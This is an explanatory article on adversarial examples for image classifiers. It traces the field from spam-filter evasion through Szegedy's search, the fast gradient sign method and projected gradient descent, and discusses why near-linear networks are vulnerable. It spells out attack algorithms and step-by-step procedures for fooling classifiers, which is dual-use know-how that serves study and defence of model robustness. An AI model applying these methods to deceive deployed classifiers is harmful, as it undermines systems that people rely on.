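# Adversarial examples as a measure of a neural network's reliability

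## What is an adversarial example, and how were they found?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input is usually a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. When someone adds a faint pattern to the pixels, the network gives the new picture a different label, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Researchers call the added pattern the perturbation.

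*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) gives two reasons to care about such inputs. An attacker might use them against a working system. Even without an attacker, they are evidence about the network, because it can do very well on ordinary test images and still fail on images almost identical to them. The size of the change needed to turn a correct answer into a wrong one is information about reliability that accuracy does not capture.

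### Classifiers, loss and two kinds of gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). It returns a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the model's answer. In a deep neural network, the function is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero.

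Training finds good weights by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The most common loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

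Attacks use nearly the same calculation. In lecture slides, Pardo (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, writes out the training step, and Pardo then writes the attack in the same form. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, they are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta).$$

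The first formula describes training. The second keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, with a plus sign so that the loss increases. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if only that value increased. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the weight gradient, works backwards from the loss through the layers. Continuing it one step further, to the pixels, takes little extra computation, so anyone with the software to train a network already has most of what they need to attack it.

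The usual way to judge a classifier is to count its mistakes on labelled images that were kept out of training. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, describes this measure as the fraction of mistakes during testing. Test accuracy is an average over images from the same source as the training images, so it does not measure how the classifier performs on an image that someone has chosen by searching for a mistake.

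Three datasets come up often in this research. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of vehicles and animals in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. ImageNet has larger photographs, and the standard task is to sort them into 1,000 classes.

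### How large is a change?

Researchers usually define "slightly altered" using a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The max norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which extends ordinary distance to many dimensions.

Suppose someone changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of a normal image file. The max norm of this change is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, or about 1.74. If they instead change only one value, from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. This second change is about 32 times larger than the first by the max norm but smaller by the Euclidean norm, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which norm was used. The largest change a test allows is called the perturbation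 budget, usually written as epsilon.

### What the attacker knows

Computing an input gradient directly requires the network's weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have full access, but researchers study white-box attacks to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

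Biggio and Roli argue in *Wild Patterns* (2017) that the term "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and what it is for, so they can guess roughly what the training images looked like. That is often enough to train a stand-in network and compute gradients on it.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong answer, and an untargeted attack accepts any.

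### Spam filters and infected PDFs

People deliberately fooled simpler classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. Biggio and Roli complain that newer papers date the field from the work on deep networks and rediscover what was already known. They trace its start to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer.

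Their filter gives positive scores to words typical of spam and negative scores to words typical of honest mail, and blocks a message if its total passes a threshold. Each change to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the altered message that gets through with the smallest total penalty, which Dalvi and colleagues named the "minimum cost camouflage". In one test the spammer could only add words, up to 20 of them, so the best plan was to add the lowest-scoring words first. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the additions and all 481 after. A second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues built around the spammer's exact strategy, missed only 93, but a real filter's designer would rarely know that strategy. The spammer had an unrealistic advantage too, because it knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped that assumption and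 worked out how to learn enough about a filter to attack it.

Classifiers that add up word scores are easy to attack, and gradients made it possible to attack more complicated ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack on any detector that computes a smooth score, high for malicious files and low for legitimate ones. The attack follows the gradient to lower the score in small steps. Whenever the altered file gets further from the original than a set limit, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. On MNIST, the attack made a simple linear classifier read a "3" as a "7", though the altered digit hardly resembled a 7.

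Their serious test was against a detector that finds infected PDF files by counting certain keywords. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on 100 files and do only slightly worse.

Small neural networks, with a single layer between input and output, looked much harder to evade, but much of this apparent robustness came from a weakness in the search. Biggio and colleagues explained that the network's score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a second term that drew the search toward known legitimate files, it evaded the networks more often.

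### The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the subject to deep learning and gave adversarial examples their name. Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, had found the effect earlier. In an interview (Scale AI, *Christian Szegedy*), he dated the discovery to 2011 and said he had set it aside for almost two years out of laziness. NIST credits his group and Biggio's with finding the gradient approach independently.

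Szegedy and colleagues started from an assumption that most people in computer vision would have granted: if a network classifies an image correctly, it should also classify correctly everything in a small enough neighbourhood of that image, because an imperceptible change does not turn a dog into a bus. They tested it by looking for the nearest counterexample. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, a classifier $f$ and some wrong label $l$, and look for the perturbation $r$ that solves

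$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The problem is to find the smallest change to the image, measured by the Euclidean norm, that makes the network label it $l$ while every pixel stays within the legal range. A spammer faces the same kind of problem when looking for the smallest change to a message's words that will get it past a filter.

Solving this exactly is hard. The label changes abruptly, so the condition $f(x+r)=l$ offers no slope for a search to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

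$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The loss here refers to the wrong label $l$, so lowering it raises the probability of that label. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If $c$ is large, the perturbation stays tiny and the image may keep its old label; if $c$ is small, the label flips but the perturbation is bigger than it had to be. So one solves the problem for a trial value of $c$, checks the label, adjusts $c$ and solves again. (The paper speaks of finding the minimum $c$ that works. With $c$ multiplying the size term, it is the largest workable value that gives the smallest perturbation.)

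For each value of $c$ they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. This produces better steps than plain gradient descent. The version they used also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

For a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, this procedure would find the true minimum. A neural network's loss has many dips, so the search may stop in one that isn't the lowest. Any adversarial example it finds is still an error at a known distance from the original input, but a closer one may exist.

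### How small the changes were

For every network they studied and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish from the original. The best-known cases come from AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, which labelled all the randomly chosen pictures they showed as "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value, was 0.0065. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an image file.

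On MNIST they measured how much distortion it took to bring several classifiers down to 0% accuracy on the training digits.

| Classifier | Error on ordinary test digits | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
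| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The two networks with hidden layers misread less than a quarter as many undistorted digits as the best linear classifier, but about the same amount of distortion was enough to make them fail. The classifier that needed the largest distortion was also the worst at reading digits. In this small sample, test error didn't predict how much distortion was needed to cause a mistake. Linear classifiers also had adversarial examples, which is consistent with the later argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) that the main cause is how nearly linear neural networks are.

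The direction of a perturbation strongly affects how many digits are misclassified. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits barely readable to a person but still left 51% correctly classified. With noise at 0.3, the two networks with hidden layers misclassified only 4 to 5% of the training digits.

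Geometry helps explain how a small adversarial perturbation can have more effect than much larger random noise. An MNIST image has 784 values, so an adversarial perturbation of 0.06 per value has a Euclidean norm of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7, and all of it points toward the error. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a norm of about 28, but it is spread over 784 directions. Its component along any one of them is typically about 1, and is as likely to point away from the error as toward it. This is also why nobody had found the problem by adding noise to test images.

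Many of the altered digits also fooled networks that the team had trained with other settings or on other digits.

### How much can each layer stretch a change?

To see where such sensitivity could come from, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the smallest number $L_k$ such that two inputs a distance $d$ apart always give outputs at most $L_k d$ apart. When layers follow one another, the constants multiply to give a bound for the whole network:

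$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x+r)\| \le L\,\|r\|, \qquad L = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K.$$

Replacing negative values with zero never moves two points further apart, so a layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the weights can stretch any input. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" calculates bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for AlexNet's eight weight layers. Their product is about 793,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which contribute their own factor.

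A small bound would guarantee that small perturbations could not change the network's classification. If $L$ were 1 and the correct class led the runner-up by 2 in the last layer's scores, reversing that lead would require a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at least $2/\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. With $L$ at 793,000, the same calculation guarantees the classification only against perturbations with a norm below about 0.0000018. Changing one pixel value by a single step out of 255 is some 2,000 times larger, so the guarantee covers no change that an image file could record.

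A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, as the paper acknowledges. To reach the full product, a perturbation would have to lie along the most stretched direction of the first layer, come out along the most stretched direction of the second, and so on through all eight. The calculation gives no reason to think that real perturbations do this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, was unpersuaded for another reason. A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the space of possible inputs, whereas adversarial examples occur near actual images, so the bounds allow these errors without explaining them. Szegedy and colleagues did suggest, on the basis of these bounds, penalising large layer bounds during training.

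### Rare but everywhere?

It seemed contradictory that errors could lie next to practically every image yet not turn up in the test set. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers. There is a fraction as close as one likes to any point on the number line, but a number drawn at random will almost never be one, because the fractions together take up no length. Adversarial inputs might likewise be so improbable that ordinary sampling misses them, yet so densely scattered that every test image has one nearby. The researchers called the regions containing such inputs "pockets" and said they did not know how often these inputs occur.

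The guess that adversarial examples are rare fits the noise experiments, but they cannot literally be dense in the way fractions are on the number line. When Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group, a member remarked that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of points without its average error changing. Shalizi agreed, but suggested it would be hard to prove that such a set exists. A simpler objection is that a network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if the wrong class leads by some margin at one point, it also leads at every point close enough to it. An adversarial example of that kind is therefore surrounded by a small volume of others, whereas a fraction has no interval around it that contains only fractions. In the MNIST experiments, Szegedy and colleagues lengthened their perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing direction, and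 every altered digit still fooled the network it was made for. The region of wrong answers therefore extends well past its nearest edge in those directions.

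## How does one gradient step fool a network?

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples with a slow search, and they could only guess why it always succeeded. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, a team that included Szegedy, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as most people then guessed. In a linear function, many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. If they are right, an attacker should be able to fool a network with one gradient calculation and one step instead of a search.

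### Many small changes add up

An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, so it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier therefore should not change its answer when every value in the image changes by less than that. It may still do so, depending on how it combines the values.

Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Write $w$ for the weights, $x$ for the image and $\eta$ for the perturbation. The output for the altered image is

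$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta .$$

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, which is a max-norm budget. Pixel $i$ adds $w_i\eta_i$ to the shift, and this is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. Each pixel then adds $\epsilon|w_i|$. If the mean absolute weight is $m$, the total is

$$w\cdot\eta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n .$$

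The budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so it doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the sum gains a term with every extra pixel.

An MNIST digit has $n = 784$ values. With $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the aligned perturbation shifts the output by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Random noise of the same size also changes every pixel by exactly 0.1, but a coin toss decides the sign at each pixel. Each pixel still moves the output by about 0.005, and the movements mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the typical shift is 0.005 × √784, or 0.14.

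Suppose the output is the score of a two-class classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic curve. The original score of 2 gives 88% confidence. Random noise of the typical size lowers the score to 1.86 and the confidence to about 87%. The aligned perturbation lowers the score to −1.92, so the probability of the original answer falls to 13% and the classifier changes its answer.

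The ratio between the two shifts is √n. It is 28 for MNIST and about 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. (Weights that vary in size reduce it somewhat. If they follow a bell curve, the MNIST ratio is about 22.)

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a matching result for changes measured by the Euclidean norm. For any linear classifier with n input dimensions, random noise must be roughly √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it causes an error. An attacker who can only combine k randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long as the smallest one. With 49 random directions on MNIST, that is only four times as long.

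Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear unit responds to whatever pattern lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the picture are far stronger.

### Are larger images easier to attack?

The shift $\epsilon m n$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$, only if the weights keep their size as $n$ grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the weights get smaller. Programmers normally start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, so that a unit with many inputs doesn't produce huge outputs. The shift then grows like √n. An ImageNet photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, which by this rule makes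 it about 14 times as vulnerable. The paper proved the rule for most common designs before training. In its experiments the rule persisted after training, although strong penalties on large gradients weakened it and eventually removed it.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) raises a second complication, that enlarging a picture can increase the original score $w\cdot x$ as well as the shift. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, fooling a linear classifier took about the same change per pixel as before.

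Results on images favour a dimension effect, though a weaker one than the formulas suggest. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to several sizes and trained separate networks on each. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and over 20 on AI-generated pictures. The square-root rule predicts a factor of about 39 if nothing else changes. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

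### The fast gradient sign method

Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. The most common nonlinear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. As long as a change to the image switches none of these units on or off, the class scores are an exactly linear function of the pixels, plus a constant. Older networks used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, and engineers tuned them to stay on the steep, nearly straight middle part. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that a perturbation computed as if the network were linear should reduce the real network's accuracy.

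To compute it, approximate the loss near the image $x$ by a straight-line expansion. With $g = \nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)$ for the input gradient,

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i .$$

This is the linear unit again, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation under a max-norm budget follows at once:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

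Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the max norm limits each pixel's change to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. A pixel that barely affects the loss therefore moves as far as one that affects it strongly, and only a pixel with a gradient of exactly zero doesn't change. To first order, the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

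A Euclidean budget works differently, because the pixels share it. A large change to one pixel leaves less for the others, and the best plan is to change each in proportion to its gradient:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* calls this variant the "Fast Gradient L2" method. For an image of two pixels with gradient (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.7. The Euclidean step is (0.06, −0.08) and raises it by about 0.5. The sign step raises the loss more, but its Euclidean length is 0.14, which exceeds the Euclidean budget.

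Either version takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas the search that Szegedy and colleagues used needs many such passes for every image. The single step is faster but can fail, because the straight-line approximation is reliable only close to the starting image and a full step of $\epsilon$ may go well beyond that. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was built for speed, not to find the closest adversarial example. If the step fails on some image, the network may still misclassify another version of that image within the budget.

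### How often one step works

For one kind of classifier the method involves no approximation at all. Logistic regression adds up weighted pixels, adds a constant $b$ and turns the score into a probability. Code the two classes as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The loss is then

$$L = \log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big),$$

which rises whenever $y(w\cdot x+b)$ falls. The FGSM perturbation is $-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it lowers that quantity by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, more than any other perturbation within the budget can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after the step, with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Guessing would have got half of them right.

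A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should tolerate shades of grey, as people do when they read the altered digits. They also thought the pattern had no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed, saying the weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7.

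The table gives the 2014 results for this model and six others. A softmax classifier extends logistic regression to many classes. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The last three models were used to test rival explanations.

| Model | Data | Epsilon | Error after FGSM | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
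| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |

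The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale from the others. Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled those images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Among the ordinary classifiers, the deep networks misclassified slightly fewer altered images than the softmax classifier, but were much more confident in their mistakes.

The famous demonstration used GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 ImageNet classifier, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which matches the smallest change in pixel value that an 8-bit image file can record, after GoogLeNet's rescaling. The network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the step and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it. It labelled an image of the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the attack did not work by adding a faint image of a gibbon.

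The step still works on newer designs. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.28% to 22.58%. But the step doesn't fool every network on every image. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, error rates in an earlier experiment on ImageNet were only about 63 to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. A budget sixteen times larger should have caused many more errors if the loss kept rising in a straight line.

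Goodfellow and colleagues counted the success of an attack that takes so little computation as evidence for their explanation. The evidence is indirect, because a curved function can also rise a long way in the direction of its gradient. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) nevertheless uses the fall in accuracy under FGSM to gauge how linear a network is.

Mathematicians have since proved that a single gradient step is enough to fool networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, considered a network with one hidden layer whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other. For an input of n values, a step along the gradient about 1/√n as long as the input almost always flips the sign. For an input the size of an MNIST digit, that is 1/28 of its length.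 Their proof didn't cover extremely wide networks, so it remained possible that these were protected. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled that out and extended the result to deeper networks. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs needed it to be nearly linear in other directions too. Random networks are untrained, so these theorems show that the weakness can exist before training starts, but not that training must preserve it.

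### Following the direction further

If the linear account is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, because any large enough perturbation roughly along the gradient should cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network with one image of a 4. They computed the sign direction once, moved the image along it by varying amounts in both directions, and plotted the network's ten class scores against the distance.

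The scores formed straight segments joined at a few bends. The network classified the image as a 4 only in a narrow band around the original. Beyond that band, it gave a wrong answer across a wide range of distances, with increasingly extreme scores. This is further evidence against the analogy with rational numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues also took the results as a sign that a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact starting point, which would help explain why one perturbation can work on many images and fool more than one network.

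A plot of one digit along one line is weak evidence about a space of 784 dimensions. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested random directions instead. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times at every noise level, and recorded how often the image kept its wrong label. Getting completely out of the wrong region took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had led into it, so the regions have real width, especially for the ImageNet network. The correctly classified originals withstood even more noise than the adversarial images.

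The claim that the segments are straight is more open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the bends and found significantly more along FGSM directions than along random ones.

### Tests of rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether a nonlinear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, would resist adversarial examples. In an RBF network, each class has a centre in the space of images, and the class's output falls off quickly with distance from that centre, whereas a linear model's score keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

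The RBF network got 55.4% of the FGSM digits wrong, but its mean confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Discarding low-confidence answers would have removed most of these errors, but not the maxout network's, which had 97.6% confidence.

But RBF units respond only near particular points and generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper versions, but every one nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted even its training data badly. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reported the same problem with a related unit and worked around it by replacing the true gradient with an artificial one during training. In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018), Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra changed the loss function and allowed the network to reject inputs rather than classify them. They reported good accuracy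 and strong resistance to attack, but only on MNIST.

Averaging several networks did little to prevent these errors, which counts against the idea that they come from each network's own quirks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks that differed in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. The group's error rate was 91.1% when the attack was computed on the whole group and 87.9% when it was computed on just one member, compared with 89.4% for a single network.

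A third proposal was that a model would be harder to fool if it were generative, meaning that it learned what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM). It misread 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of the altered ones. They concluded that being generative is not enough to protect a model, but acknowledged that some other generative model might do better.

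They also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of size 0.25 added to every pixel. FGSM still caused 86.2% errors with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, which suggests that networks don't fail simply because they have never seen disturbed images. The worked example suggests that training on noise helped so little because random noise hardly changes a linear output, so the networks saw almost nothing like the aligned perturbation.

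### Confident answers to pure noise

The linear account also predicts that a classifier will be confident about inputs that resemble no class. If scores grow along straight lines, they should be extreme far from the training data, where these inputs lie. Goodfellow and colleagues called them "rubbish class examples". They are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because those start from a correctly classified image.

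In the test, classifiers trained on MNIST received 10,000 images of random noise, and a result counted as an error if any digit received a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with 92.8% mean confidence. This is partly because its final layer makes the ten digit probabilities add up to one, and there is no output for "none of these". Using ten independent outputs only reduced the error rate to 68%. The softmax classifier made errors on 59.8% of the images, and the RBF network made none.

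The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. An attacker can target a particular class by adding to the noise one gradient step toward that class. On CIFAR-10, this made the network classify noise as the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Shortly before, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had produced similar "fooling images" by simulated evolution over tens of thousands of generations.

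Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to reject all the plain noise, but adding a gradient step to the noise fooled it again. Later theory supports their account of the cause. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that networks made of linear pieces are almost always highly confident far enough from the data.

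### Test accuracy and understanding

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that labelling the test data correctly does not imply that a model understands its task or has learned the concepts that determine the right label. They compared classifiers with excellent test results to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on naturally occurring images but collapses on images that don't occur naturally.

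The experiments support the narrower half of this claim well. A network can misread under 1% of test digits and still be wrong, at over 90% confidence, about most images on a short line leading away from them, and its test accuracy doesn't reveal these errors. The claim about understanding is harder to establish from the same results. The RBF network was the best of the models at having low confidence when it was wrong, yet it generalised poorly and hardly understood any better what makes a digit a 4.

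Goodfellow and colleagues blamed this vulnerability on the preference for models that are easy to train, since the near-linearity that helps training also helps the attacker. They thought deep networks could be repaired, because a network with a large enough hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different answers. Ordinary training does not reward this, but when they added FGSM examples to the training data, the network became partly resistant to the attack.

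## How do stronger methods search for errors?

FGSM tries only one perturbation per image and can miss errors elsewhere within the budget, so researchers have built attacks that search for longer. Some look for the perturbation within a fixed budget that raises the loss most. Others, like the one Szegedy and colleagues used, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

If the nearest error to an image is at a distance of 0.02, every budget of 0.02 or more contains an error. Finding that distance therefore shows which budgets contain an error, whereas a fixed-budget search has to be repeated for each new budget. Neither search is exact for large networks. Any error an attack finds is real, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might have succeeded.

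### Why one step can miss

Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel value $x$, with $L(x) = x - 2x^2$. The original image is at $x = 0$ and the budget is 0.5. The slope at 0 is 1, so FGSM increases $x$ by the full 0.5. The loss there is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as at the start. A step of 0.25 would have reached the maximum, where the loss is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. FGSM moved in the right direction but went too far, because the slope falls to zero at 0.25 and is negative beyond it.

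One stronger method takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) called this the basic iterative method. Each step moves every pixel by 1/255 in the direction given by the sign of the current gradient, then clips any pixel that has moved more than epsilon from its original value. They used 10 steps for an epsilon of 8/255 and 20 steps for 16/255, enough to reach the edge of the permitted region.

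They compared the two methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using Google's Inception v3 classifier. As in the ImageNet experiment described earlier, raising the budget to 32/255 hardly helped the single step. The iterative method fooled the network more often than the single step at every budget below 48/255, but larger budgets did not improve it further. At 128/255 the single step brought accuracy close to zero, but people could not recognise those images either.

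### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same loop but started it from random points. This attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative of the loss.) For a max-norm budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the permitted region, where every pixel is within epsilon of its original value.
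2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region, by moving each pixel that has left it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point, and keep the best result from all the starts.

With $\Pi$ for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

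$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y;\theta)\big)\Big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. Their strongest attack took 20 steps, far more than it needed to reach the edge of the allowed region, so it could also search along the edge.

Extra steps and extra starts both find more errors. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist attacks, then tested it with a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps from one start. With 20 starts, PGD lowered accuracy to 90.4% using 40 steps per start and 89.3% using 100. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

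A search that climbs from a random point could easily get stuck on a low peak in the loss. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final points were about as far apart as random points in the region, so the searches had reached many different peaks. These peaks were all nearly the same height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on input gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD.

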